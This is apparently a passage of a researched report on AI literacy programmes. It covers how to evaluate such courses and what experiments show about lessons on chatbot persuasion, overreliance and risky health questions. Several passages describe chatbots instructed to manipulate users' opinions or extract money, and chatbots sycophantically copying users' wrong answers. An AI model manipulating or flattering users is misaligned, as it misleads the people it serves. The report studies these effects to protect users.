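Half of the student course teaches students to use AI by writing prompts and evaluating outputs, and the remaining quarter covers responsible use. The figures for the public course are the least certain. Amii says it covers how AI technologies work, how to recognise opportunities and risks, and how to judge when and how to use AI. Cam Linke, Amii's chief executive, told Cole in the interview *Q&A* that the public course was more focused on "the civic side of things", while the student course was more about readiness for work. He had no specific measure of AI literacy and preferred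 to talk about giving people "agency".

The spread of chatbots explains the change since 2018. When Finland wrote its course, most people had no AI tool they could talk to, so there was little to teach about using one. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, millions of people were using AI before anyone had explained it to them, and practical advice became more urgent.

A teacher can explain in under an hour how a language model picks its words, where its scores come from and what search adds. Much of the Finnish course covers methods that chatbot users never encounter, so 45 well-chosen minutes could help them more than 20 hours on search trees and regression. But a 90-minute course also has to cover privacy, bias, misinformation and everyday uses, and an explanation of tokens and training would be easy to cut.

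### Who is left out

The Canadian initiative has numerical targets for students and teachers but none for the general public. Students and teachers are the easiest people to count and reach because they belong to institutions that can offer them a course. A retired person, with no campus or employer to do that, would have to hear about the course, decide it was meant for them, and find a library or community group that offers it.

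Finland's experience suggests that many older people won't sign up for AI literacy courses. Only a quarter of those who sign up for its Elements of AI course are over 45, according to Aschemann, while about half of the EU's population is. The comparison is loose because the course has students all over the world, but the gap is large. Older people are also frequent targets of the impersonation frauds that AI makes easier.

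Canada's strategy names public libraries and community organisations as partners, especially in rural, remote and northern regions, and mentions seniors' centres as places to learn. But the finished public course will be available in English and French, which leaves out people who read neither well, including some recent immigrants.

Far more people never enrol in AI literacy programmes than drop out of them, though organisers tend to worry about the dropouts. In Czechia, 37,288 people signed up for Elements of AI, about 0.3% of a population of nearly 11 million. Even in Finland, where the course was unusually successful, 98% of people had still not been taught in 2021. People who volunteer for a long course on AI are also probably more curious about it, and more confident with computers, than those who don't.

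More people can spare 90 minutes for a course than 30 hours, but short courses don't help people who don't want to take one. According to the strategy's figures, only 24% of people in Canada say they have had any AI training.

A publicity campaign could reach some of the rest. In the United States, Senators Todd Young and Brian Schatz introduced a bill in 2025 that would direct the Commerce Department to run one, telling the public about AI's benefits and risks and how to recognise AI-generated material. Commerce is the parent department of NIST, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so the campaign would be closer to a safety body than any of the courses above. An advert can't explain how a language model works, but it could advise a grandfather to hang up and call his granddaughter's usual number if she rings asking for money, in case the voice is a fake.

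## How can one tell whether a programme worked?

Organisers of AI literacy programmes mostly report how many people they reached, because enrolments are easy to count. To find out whether a course did any good, an evaluator has to look at what happened to those people afterwards.

Suppose a public library runs a 90-minute course on chatbots and faked voices. The table lists six outcomes the library could measure, with invented results, roughly in order of how much the outcomes matter to the learners.

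| Outcome | Example of a good result | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 200 people enrol and 150 finish | The library can attract and keep an audience | Whether anyone learned anything |
| Satisfaction | 95% would recommend the course | People found it worth their time | Whether the parts they enjoyed were accurate or useful |
| Knowledge | Learners do better on a test than similar people who haven't taken the course | They know more about AI | Whether they use what they know |
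| Calibrated trust | They reject more of a chatbot's wrong answers without rejecting many right ones | They can judge answers when someone asks them to | Whether they do so at home, in a hurry |
| Behaviour | More of them check a drug dose with a pharmacist than similar people do | The course changed a habit | Whether the habit prevents harm |
| Harm avoided | Fewer of them lose money to faked voices than similar people do | The course protected people | Which part of it helped, and whether it would work elsewhere |

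The outcomes have a rough order, but people can skip some of them. A grandmother who agrees a password with her grandchildren may be safe from faked voices without knowing how software copies a voice.

Reduced harm is the hardest outcome to measure because serious harm is rare. Suppose one person in 100 loses money to a faked voice each year, and a course would halve that rate. By the usual statistical formula, a study would need about 4,700 people who took the course and 4,700 who didn't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few programmes could afford that, so evaluators usually measure knowledge, trust or behaviour, and then have to argue that improving these reduces harm.

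Adoption, one of the Canadian government's main aims, isn't on the ladder. A survey can show that more people use AI after a course, but they may be using it badly.

### Self-ratings and tests

Researchers measure AI literacy mainly with self-report scales, on which people rate their own knowledge or skill, and performance tests, which have right and wrong answers. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave both to schoolteachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan. Participants rated statements such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices." In one test question, they had to choose which of four tasks about a video game called for a high temperature, the setting that makes a chatbot's output more random. The correct answer was brainstorming new designs for a character. A teacher could confidently agree with the statement about devices and still get this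 question wrong.

*A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024) found 16 scales, the oldest from 2021. Thirteen relied on self-report and three were performance tests. The scales' developers had usually checked that the questions fitted together statistically, but few had checked whether scores change when people learn something. None had estimated measurement error, which is how much a person's score varies when nothing about the person has changed. Without that estimate, an evaluator can't easily tell whether a three-point rise in the average is a small gain or noise.

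Self-ratings would still be a cheap substitute for tests if people who rated themselves highly also scored highly. Researchers check this with a correlation, which is 1 when two measures rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 when they have no straight-line relationship. The first three results below come from a review by Verí (2026), in *Beyond AI Literacy*, and the last comes from Zhang and colleagues.

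| People who took both | Number | Correlation between self-rating and test score |
|---|---|---|
| German-speaking adults | 120 | 0.21 |
| German-speaking adults | 514 | 0.04 |
| German-speaking adults | 2,131 | 0.05 |
| Teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan | 288 | 0.07 to 0.24, depending on the skills compared |

Even with a correlation of 0.24, self-ratings account for only about 6% of the variation in test scores. Verí combined the three German-language results into an average correlation of about 0.06, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to 0.16. This evidence is limited because one research programme produced all three results with versions of the same questionnaire, and the largest study contains a statistical inconsistency that Verí couldn't resolve.

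Imprecise measures weaken any correlation, but that doesn't explain much here. Statisticians can correct for it with a measure called reliability, which is 1 for a perfectly consistent test. For the 514 adults, the test had a reliability of 0.83 and the questionnaire 0.77:

corrected correlation = 0.04 ÷ √(0.83 × 0.77) = 0.05

A more likely explanation is that people compare themselves with those around them. A computer science student may feel ignorant among her classmates, while the only chatbot user in a family may feel like an expert.

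Self-ratings can be too high or too low. Zhang and colleagues sorted their teachers into six groups, including one of 43 who rated themselves highly but scored poorly and another of 59 who rated themselves low but scored near the average. The study doesn't settle whether training makes people overconfident. In the results, Zhang and colleagues report overestimation only among teachers with earlier AI training, but in the discussion they describe it as milder among those teachers than among the others.

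A rise in self-ratings is therefore poor evidence that a course taught anything. A cheerful instructor could raise everyone's confidence without teaching them much, while a good one might lower it by showing people how much they hadn't known.

Self-report is the right measure if the aim is to make nervous beginners feel more confident. Questions about habits may also work better than questions about ability. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire on how people check and reflect on AI's answers, and people with higher scores judged real claims more accurately with a chatbot's help.

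### What the newer tests can do

Since Lintner's review, researchers have published several performance tests that an evaluator could use. GLAT, a test of generative AI literacy, has 20 multiple-choice questions, and its developers tried it on 355 students in higher education. In a separate study of 83 people, GLAT scores were better than self-ratings at predicting how well participants did on tasks with a chatbot.

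*Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) describes AICOS, a 51-question test for adults. Its developers tried out 107 questions and dropped most of those that were far too easy or too hard, simple to guess, or poor at separating strong from weak candidates. They kept a few that missed these standards because no other question covered the same content. A 12-question version followed in 2026. The typical German-speaking adult gets 8 of the 12 right, so a programme could compare its learners with a wider population. However, only the short version's total score is reliable, so an evaluator can't use it to show, for example, that a course improved people's grasp of ethics but not their understanding of how AI works.

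A test also has to match what the course taught. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), people who took a course for AI users also took a general AI literacy test. Those who did well on it tended to do well on the course's own quizzes, but the general test did not appear to measure what people had learned from the course. An evaluator who used only the general test might have concluded that the course had failed.

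Technical vocabulary causes another mismatch. Zhang and colleagues object that some GLAT questions concern tokenization (cutting text into tokens) and retrieval-augmented generation (giving a model search results to work from). A teacher who doesn't know these terms may still know that a chatbot can misread a web page it has found. Like lessons, test questions also go out of date, so a learner may lose marks on an old test for answers that are correct about current AI.

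Chatbots have also made it easier to cheat on tests of AI knowledge. People who took the AICOS test were asked to promise not to use outside help, and software checked whether they left the test page. When researchers let people use AI during a test, they can end up measuring the AI's ability instead of the person's. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) points out that AI working alone does well on many of the tasks used in such tests. A library could give its knowledge test on paper, and for a test with AI allowed, it could choose questions that the AI gets wrong on its own.

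### Measuring whether people trust the right answers

Knowledge tests don't show whether people rely on AI sensibly because, as Verí notes, someone can know a great deal about AI and still rely on it poorly. Trust questionnaires don't either, because whether high trust is reasonable depends on how reliable the system is.

The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI system's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. An evaluator can measure this by giving people a mix of correct and wrong answers and counting how many of each they accept.

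In an invented example, an AI gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Before a course, the average learner accepts 76 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Groups A and B then take different courses and judge another 100 answers of the same kind.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Gap between the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 76 (95%) | 16 (80%) | 15 points |
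| Group A afterwards | 60 (75%) | 12 (60%) | 15 points |
| Group B afterwards | 72 (90%) | 8 (40%) | 50 points |

Group A's students have only become more distrustful. Their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers have both fallen by 20 points, though their teacher could truthfully report that they now accept a quarter fewer wrong answers. Group B's students have learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the gap between their two acceptance rates has grown from 15 points to 50.

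Counting good decisions leads to a similar conclusion. Before the course, the average learner made 80, accepting 76 right answers and rejecting 4 wrong ones. After the course, group A made only 68 and group B made 84.

That count treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they often aren't. Rejecting a correct drug dose may cost someone a phone call to a pharmacist, while accepting a wrong one could put them in hospital. If accepting a wrong answer is *c* times as bad as rejecting a right one, the total harm is:

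harm = right answers rejected + *c* × wrong answers accepted

This comes to 4 + 16*c* before the course, 20 + 12*c* for group A and 8 + 8*c* for group B. Group B always does better than group A, but group A also does better than before if *c* is more than 4. Plain distrust can therefore be an improvement where mistakes are dangerous enough, although learning which answers to trust is better still.

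A real test of this kind needs many people. If one learner sees 20 wrong answers and accepts 40% of them, that rate has a margin of error of about 21 points either way. The test also needs many wrong answers, and the best models now make few mistakes on easy questions, so evaluators have to collect wrong answers on purpose. But learners who see a wrong answer to one question in five may become warier than they would be at home.

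Tests of whether people can supervise AI agents are even less developed. Verí found no validated test that covers everything this requires, such as limiting what an agent may do, recovering from its errors and checking its work independently.

### The PISA test of 2029

Governments will soon have an international measure of teenagers' AI literacy. The OECD's PISA survey tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, plus an extra subject each round, which in 2029 will be media and AI literacy. ACER, the Australian research organisation that will run the survey, says it will cover more than 90 countries and economies.

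Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues (2026), in *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL) Assessment Framework*, published a first draft of the plan, which the OECD will revise. They divide the subject into five abilities:

- reflecting and acting ethically and responsibly;
- gaining access to media and AI tools and using them;
- analysing and evaluating content;
- taking part and collaborating online;
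- creating content.

Their expert group recommends giving a quarter of the test time to analysing and evaluating and another quarter to creating.

Some questions will be short. They might ask students to choose which of several situations they would use a chatbot in, or to decide which pictures are adverts or made by AI. In longer tasks, students will work in a simulated computer environment with tools such as a web browser, search results and a chat program. Vargas-Madriz and colleagues want the longer tasks because a student's answer to an abstract question may differ from what the student would do. For example, a student who knows that he ought to check a news story may not open a second tab to do so when the test leaves the choice to him.

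The 2029 results could show which skills teenagers lack and how widely those skills vary, but not whether a particular programme worked. If Finnish students outscore British ones, the cause could be Finland's schools, its newspapers or something else, and there will be no earlier results in this subject to compare them with. The test also leaves out adults, the main audience for courses like Canada's public one. Since it covers media literacy as well, a student could probably do well without knowing how a language model produces an answer.

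### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

The simplest way to evaluate a course is to test people on the first day and again on the last. If the average rises, the course may not be the cause, though the organisers will be tempted to credit it.

Average test scores can rise even if nobody learns anything, because the people who take the second test may not be the same as those who took the first. Suppose that in a class of 100, 20 well-prepared people score 70% on the first test and the other 80 score 45%, so the average is 50%. If only the well-prepared people finish, and they learn nothing, the final average is 70%, and the organisers could announce a gain of 20 points. This is a serious risk for long online courses such as Elements of AI, which most people who sign up never finish.

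Comparing only the people who took both tests removes that error, but their scores may still rise for reasons other than the programme. Some will remember the questions or will have looked up the answers they were unsure of. Evaluators can reduce this effect by writing two equally difficult versions of the test, giving each version to half the class, and swapping them for the second test.

People also learn about AI outside the course, by reading the news, talking to colleagues and trying new products. Public views of AI can shift within a month without any teaching, as Americans' expectations of a Nobel-level discovery did. If a company releases a better chatbot model halfway through a course, learners may also accept fewer wrong answers simply because the chatbot gives fewer.

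A course's effect is harder to measure when people volunteer for it. Someone who signs up is already curious about AI and might have learned as much from a few videos. The organisers can't know without a control group, a set of similar people who haven't taken the course.

### A design that would give a better answer

The fairest way to form a control group is to choose at random who takes the course first. If 800 people sign up, the organisers can draw lots, teach 400 now and ask the other 400 to wait. Both groups will contain about the same mixture of curious, nervous and experienced people. With 400 in each, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting a small improvement in test scores, equal to a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores spread).

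Suppose the people who take the course improve from 50% to 62%, while those who are waiting improve from 50% to 57%. A before-and-after study would credit the course with 12 points, but its real effect is about 5:

effect = (62 − 50) − (57 − 50) = 5 points

The evaluators should test everyone again after about three months. If the course group has fallen to 58% and the waiting group is still at 57%, most of the benefit has gone. The waiting group can't start the course until after this last test, because the evaluators need a group that hasn't taken it for comparison.

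Everyone assigned to the course should also stay in the results, including those who dropped out. This usually makes the course look less effective, but it measures the effect of offering the course, which is what a government should want to know. It won't show what would happen to people who never sign up. To learn about them, evaluators could offer the course in randomly chosen places and survey a sample of all residents, including those who ignored the offer.

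Few programmes can open everywhere at once, so organisers can stagger the rollout and use the libraries still waiting as a control group. They use a lottery to decide which libraries start in January, April or July, and test people at all the libraries each time a group starts. Public agencies may prefer this to turning people away, because every library eventually gets the course. The study needs dozens of libraries, not two or three, because people who use the same library tend to resemble one another.

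Canada has a good opportunity to do this because Amii planned to offer its public course through community organisations before opening it to everyone online. Amii could choose by lottery which organisations go first, test people at all of them, and finish the comparison before the online version opens. The 12-question AICOS test would be short enough, though someone would first have to check that it works in English and French. A short exercise with right and wrong chatbot answers would show whether learners had become better at judging which answers to trust. A few weeks later, the evaluators could ask both groups to use a chatbot for an ordinary health question and record how many checked its answer elsewhere.

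### What real programmes have measured

The best-known evidence on Elements of AI, the Finnish course, concerns its reach. When the course passed a million users, the University of Helsinki's *Elements of AI has introduced one million people to the basics* gave the shares who were women or over 45. These figures showed that the course had attracted people who seldom take computer science courses, which was one of its aims.

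Certificates are better evidence than enrolments, since learners have to work through the exercises to earn one. But people who already understood probability could pass without learning any, and the course is graded pass or fail, according to Roos, its lead instructor. A certificate therefore doesn't show how much someone knows, how much of it they learned from the course or whether they remember it a year later. Tests like AICOS could help measure all three. An evaluator would have to remove one of its 51 questions, which comes from Elements of AI, because the course's students may already have seen it.

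A much more thoroughly evaluated programme taught Americans about an earlier new technology, nanotechnology, which is the engineering of things a few billionths of a metre across. The programme, the Nanoscale Informal Science Education Network, linked museums and universities. *NISE Net Years 6-10 Evaluation Summary Report* (Bequette, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) puts its funding from the US National Science Foundation at more than $41.7 million and its reach at 30.4 million people over ten years, or about $1.40 per person. The network set its goals in advance, employed evaluation teams at several museums and published their methods, so outsiders can check what the evidence supports.

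Its yearly festival, NanoDays, shows how hard it is even to count an audience. Svarovsky, Tranby and colleagues (2015), in *Summative Study of NanoDays 2014 Events*, estimated attendance from the number of activity kits the network had sent out. They multiplied the number of large museums, small museums, universities and unclassified sites by typical figures from studies in 2009 and 2010:

63 × 3,496 + 119 × 1,231 + 63 × 1,365 + 5 × 1,231 = 458,887

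The result is an estimate, despite its apparent precision, because nobody counted visitors that year. It counts encounters, meaning times that someone took part in an activity, so a child who tried four activities could count four times. For all the festivals from 2008 to 2015, the same method gave between 3.0 and 3.7 million encounters. A summary by the NISE Network reported that NanoDays had reached 7.2 million people. The higher figure may include people who used the kits at other times of year, but the difference shows that reach figures are hard to interpret unless they are defined.

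Svarovsky and colleagues surveyed 326 adults at nine museums hosting the NanoDays festival, and 98% found it enjoyable. These museums had all run the festival at least twice before, so newer hosts might have had less success.

To measure learning, the evaluators asked adults how confident they were in talking about nanotechnology before and after the event. On a scale from 1 to 4, average confidence in describing how very small objects behave differently from others rose from 1.90 to 2.56, and confidence also rose on the other four questions. The evaluators did not compare the visitors with similar people who had missed the event, although a single visit leaves little time for other influences. The bigger problem is that the visitors rated themselves. Their ratings may be more accurate than general self-ratings of AI literacy because each concerns a specific task, but nobody checked whether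 the visitors could do the tasks.

The volunteers who ran the activities gained more confidence than the visitors, probably because they spent longer with the material. However, only about 7% of the volunteers answered the survey, and the keenest were probably the most likely to reply. About half of those who answered were graduate students or undergraduates who had already chosen their subject.

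In a later study from the network, *Summative Study of the Public Impacts of Nano-Rich Organizations*, Guberman, Milavetz and colleagues (2016) examined what 203 organisations offered and interviewed 19 staff members at 14 of them. Most of the staff interviewed believed that they were getting their messages across. Despite the study's title, Guberman and colleagues state that they measured only the potential for effects on the public, not actual effects.

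Bequette and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the network had met its goal of increasing public understanding, citing the rise in confidence as their evidence. The evaluators had asked hundreds of adults how confident they were that they could describe one example of how tiny objects behave differently. Asking those adults to describe an example would have been a better test, and an easy one to add.

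## Does learning how AI works change what people believe and do?

Researchers have begun to test lessons about AI experimentally. Most of the lessons take less than 20 minutes. They can change how people explain a chatbot's mistakes and make people harder to persuade. There is much less evidence that they help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and in one small experiment the lesson may have made people worse at it.

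### Explaining a chatbot's mistakes

In the most hands-on lesson, students used a website to train a tiny language model on their own laptops. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (Pope and Tedre, 2026) studied this lesson with first-year students in a compulsory computing course at a Finnish university. The students chose a model size and some text to train on, such as Shakespeare or children's stories. They then watched the model's output change from random characters to fairly coherent text, usually within minutes.

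Before and after this homework, the students explained in writing how and why language models sometimes produce wrong or strange text. Among the 162 who completed every step, mentions of misconceptions fell from 37 to 10, and mentions of the training data rose from 20 to 62. The misconceptions included the ideas that a model searches the web badly or mistranslates from English into Finnish.

Pope and Tedre had no control group that got a different lesson, so the exercise may not explain all of the change in answers. The course hadn't yet covered machine learning, which rules out one other explanation. But a page of text explaining that models learn from data might have changed the answers just as much as the building exercise did.

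Some of the new answers were also only partly right. Students often blamed mistakes on too little training data or too short a training run. That was true of the models they had just built, but a commercial chatbot trained on a vast amount of text still makes mistakes, for instance when it randomly selects a wrong word. Some commercial chatbots also do search the web, sometimes badly.

Pope and Tedre didn't test whether the students later used chatbots differently. Other researchers have tested behaviour, including how easily a chatbot can change someone's mind.

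### Resisting a persuasive chatbot

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tried a four-sentence lesson. It warned people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

The two experiments involved 3,208 Americans from an online panel. Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, had at least three exchanges with a chatbot that researchers had instructed to change that opinion, and then gave the opinion again. The first experiment was about housing policy, and the second covered 15 political questions. Opinions shifted about 48% less among participants who had read the warning than among those who hadn't, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%.

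The effect looks smaller when measured in points. People without the warning moved by about 8 points on average on the 100-point scale, and the warning reduced the change by about 2 points, which is a quarter rather than half. The results probably differ because the two calculations weight the two experiments differently, so "about half" is best treated as a rough estimate.

In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this gave them no detectable extra protection. The warning didn't measurably lower people's general trust in AI.

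Resisting persuasion isn't always a benefit. Other researchers have used chatbots to talk people out of conspiracy theories, and someone who has read the warning might resist those conversations too. Orchinik and Rand left that question for later work. Their warning is mainly that whoever controls a chatbot may have a motive, and it contains almost nothing about how a language model works.

In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), Fan, Ge and colleagues did explain the training process, using a game that takes about 15 minutes. The player acts as a language model. She picks the next word in a sentence, then imitates sample answers, and finally chooses which of two replies people would prefer. A penalty score rises when she chooses badly. The control group watched a video about the history of AI.

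Afterwards, each of the 274 participants, all US adults recruited online, talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money for no particular cause, or steered them towards a "featured" hotel. Participants who had played the game had 42% lower odds of going along with the chatbot. This estimate is very uncertain, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%.

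In the control group, 32.4% of those whom the chatbot asked for money without a cause agreed to pay. If the overall effect applied to this scenario, the figure for players of the game would be:

new odds = (0.324 ÷ 0.676) × 0.58 = 0.28, or about 22% of people

The game would then have stopped about one person in ten from paying. However, the money was imaginary, and people may be more careful with their own.

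Players were also less likely to give to the charity, so the game seems to have made them somewhat more reluctant to give in general. Among those who paid, players gave more to the charity than the control group ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). That could reflect better judgment, but these figures leave out everyone who refused to pay.

Understanding the training process may not have been what protected people. The game also included examples of manipulative text and had players write persuasive messages about losing weight. Players rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards, but this rise did not explain why they were less persuaded. They may instead have learned to recognise persuasive tactics, which a teacher could show them without explaining how models are trained.

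*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on an AI when writing if they had been told about values it might have. As with the political warning, relying less is an improvement only if the AI's help was misleading.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

For facts and calculations, the aim is appropriate reliance, so a lesson has to do more than put people off.

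Early experiments were encouraging. In 2021, Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin found that people overrelied on AI less after reading a short warning that it performs worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. They then studied brief lessons for people without technical training in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022). In 2023, Morrill and Noetel reported that a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and the opposite mistake of ignoring good advice. These experiments used simulated AI systems, and people may respond differently to a fluent chatbot.

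Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, describe those earlier results and report a less encouraging one of their own. They randomly assigned 36 Estonian students in their last year of school to read one of two texts. The full text, which students spent about four minutes on, explained that ChatGPT predicts the next token, showed screenshots of its mistakes and gave advice on using it. The control text was a short general introduction.

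All the students then saw eight mathematical puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of which were wrong, and decided whether to accept each one.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control text | 81% | 56% | 25 points |
| Full text | 63% | 49% | 14 points |

The full text made students more distrustful but no better at judging answers. They rejected many more right answers. They also accepted slightly fewer wrong ones, but that difference could easily be due to chance. On average, students made 4.6 good decisions out of eight after the full text and 5.0 after the control text.

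The experiment had too few students to prove the claim in its title. The full text could have lowered their acceptance of wrong answers by as much as 27 points or raised it by as much as 13. The evidence that students rejected more right answers is stronger, but that result also needs repeating with more people.

This kind of backfire does more harm as chatbots improve. If people accepted answers at the rates in the table but the chatbot was right 95% of the time, readers of the control text would make about 79 good decisions in 100, and readers of the full text about 63. The extra distrust would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did nearly 50 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. In practice, people would probably notice that the chatbot was usually right and adjust, but a lesson built around screenshots of old mistakes would slow them down.

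In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested warnings and other aids on a larger scale. Their 400 online participants answered logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. Some saw a disclaimer urging them to check the advice, some saw highlighting on words where the model's output was uncertain, and some got guidance without a direct answer.

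These aids reduced overreliance, but people generally also made less use of good advice. Only the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance, and only on the logic questions. Guidance without a direct answer encouraged people to rely on themselves, but they took much longer. Telling a class to "always check" is much the same advice as the disclaimer, so a teacher might expect similarly mixed results.

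In Peters and Scharlau's *Interacting with fallible AI*, participants sorted images of geometric shapes with the help of AI advice that the researchers deliberately made worse during the experiment. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a summary from TRR 318, the German research centre behind the work.

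The likely problem in all these experiments is that a general warning doesn't help anyone find the mistake. A student who can't solve a puzzle can't tell which of ChatGPT's solutions is wrong, however suspicious she is. Puppart and Aru also found that their text didn't make students take longer to decide, though students who spent longer on wrong answers tended to accept fewer of them.

### Teaching a habit instead of a warning

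More promising results come from lessons that taught people what to do at a particular moment.

Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, ran a two-hour workshop at a French school for students aged 13 to 15. They explained how language models write text and why they make mistakes. Students then practised in small groups, predicting whether a prompt would work, trying it, judging the answer, and revising the prompt or asking another question if the answer fell short.

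Two days later, 76 of these students and a control group of 40 who hadn't attended the workshop worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts secretly left out important information. Students from the workshop accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the control group, while the two groups accepted the good prompts at similar rates. After accepting a poor prompt, students from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, and the control group did so 28% of the time.

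Students who attended the workshop gave only slightly better final answers, averaging 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3 for the other students. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable instead of randomly assigning individual students, so a class with a better science teacher might have done better anyway. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the test, and if they were weaker students, their absence would make the workshop look more effective than it was. Still, the doubling of follow-up questions is harder to explain by a difference in science ability.

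Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, taught adults which health questions are risky to ask ChatGPT. They worked with six members of the public to make an animation and a set of images, then randomly assigned 592 Australians to see the animation, the images or neither. All the participants had used ChatGPT, and none had a university education.

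People who saw the animation rated their intention to ask ChatGPT riskier questions at 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.7 for those who saw the images and 3.1 for the control group. The riskier questions included whether to see a doctor about a set of symptoms and what a blood test result means. The difference between the animation and control groups is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for a short lesson. Intentions to ask safer questions, such as what a health condition is, hardly differed between the groups.

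The lesson therefore lowered people's trust in ChatGPT overall but discouraged only the risky uses, which the Estonian text and the general warnings mostly failed to do. However, this test was easier, because the researchers asked about the same questions that participants had just heard were risky. People also may not act on the intentions they report in a survey, for example when their child has a fever at night and the clinic is closed.

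Training people to write prompts only partly corrected for chatbots' tendency to agree with the user in a study by Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*. Sixty people ranked items for a survival exercise on their own, then made a final ranking with an AI assistant, both before and after the training. Training that focused on this tendency made the assistant less likely to copy a user's wrong ranking, so its advice improved. But errors still spread through the conversations, and Koyuturk and colleagues concluded that the design of the systems would also have to change.

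### Beliefs about minds, and attachment

Chen and colleagues' video about language models as machines did not lower people's ratings of AI's mental capacities. Ratings of emotional capacities had very little room to fall, because people who hadn't seen the video about AI companions already gave them an average of 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. The same people rated cognitive capacities, such as knowing and remembering things, at about 4.5. It isn't clear that a lower cognitive rating would have been more accurate, since that depends on what a person means by "knowing".

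Using a flawed system had some effect where the explanation hadn't. In the second experiment, people answered eight factual questions with the help of an invented assistant, either before or after rating language models. Half of the assistant's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. People who used the assistant first rated the models' cognitive capacities lower, both among those who had watched the video about tools (4.8 against 5.3) and among those who had watched the companion video (5.4 against 5.8). Across all the groups combined, however, the difference could have been due to chance.

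These ratings don't measure attachment. Chen and colleagues mentioned emotional dependence as a danger but didn't study people who use chatbots for company. They called for research on longer and more personal conversations. Their results give little reason to expect that explaining tokens would help a lonely person, since most people in the experiments already doubted that language models have feelings.

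### Do people who know more overrate themselves?

People who know more about AI may be worse at judging how well they use it. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which everyone who used ChatGPT overestimated their own performance, and people with higher AI literacy overestimated theirs more than beginners did.

The study didn't test a lesson, so it can't show that learning about AI makes people overconfident. People who are confident with computers may both learn more about AI and expect to do well when they use it. But overconfidence matters whatever its cause, since someone who is sure of an answer has little reason to check it. As *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) argues, an illusion of competence can keep people from relying on AI appropriately.

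Randomised experiments give some reason for concern. People who watched the machine or tool videos by Chen and colleagues felt more confident that they could get language models to do what they wanted. The tool group averaged 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the group that watched no video. But none of the videos changed how often people followed the assistant's answers. Watching any of the videos also made people surer of their ratings of AI's mental capacities, whether or not the video had changed those ratings.

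The Estonian students who read the full text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, just before they rejected many right answers. But they weren't more confident in their own solutions to the puzzles.

Bo and colleagues found a related problem. In some situations, people's confidence rose more when they had made the wrong decision about whether to follow the AI than when they had made the right one. A short exercise in which learners guess their score and then see the real one would at least show them how far off they were, but few of the lessons described so far included anything similar.

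### Explaining the mechanism or showing the error rate

A teacher could use a ten-minute lesson to explain how a chatbot picks its words or to tell students how often it is wrong. None of these trials directly compared the two approaches for a modern chatbot, but research on earlier systems suggests what effects each can have.

Knowing how often a system is right helps people decide whether to follow it at all. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that when people had a computer's help in spotting deceptive writing, telling them how well the machine performed could further improve their results. But in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), neither written guidelines nor a statement of the system's accuracy significantly raised people's trust in it. Some participants found the training useful but couldn't understand why the system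 had picked out particular words.

In three randomised experiments, Lu and Yin found that when people get little feedback on a system's performance, they judge it by how often it agrees with them on questions where they feel confident (*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*). This is a poor guide to accuracy, because a person with confident but mistaken beliefs about medicine would trust a chatbot that shared them.

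A single error rate doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 out of 100 health questions right, missing 2 of the 80 general questions and 8 of the 20 about a particular patient. Someone who knows only the overall rate and checks 20 answers at random will find about 2 of the 10 errors, while someone who knows that questions about a particular patient are riskier can check those 20 and find 8.

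The Australian animation gave people this second kind of knowledge, and it is the best example here of a lesson that discouraged risky uses without discouraging safer ones. Such knowledge is also more useful than a test score. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) raises the question of what 85% accuracy on a standard AI test would mean to an ordinary user, and recommends simpler summaries of the performance people can expect.

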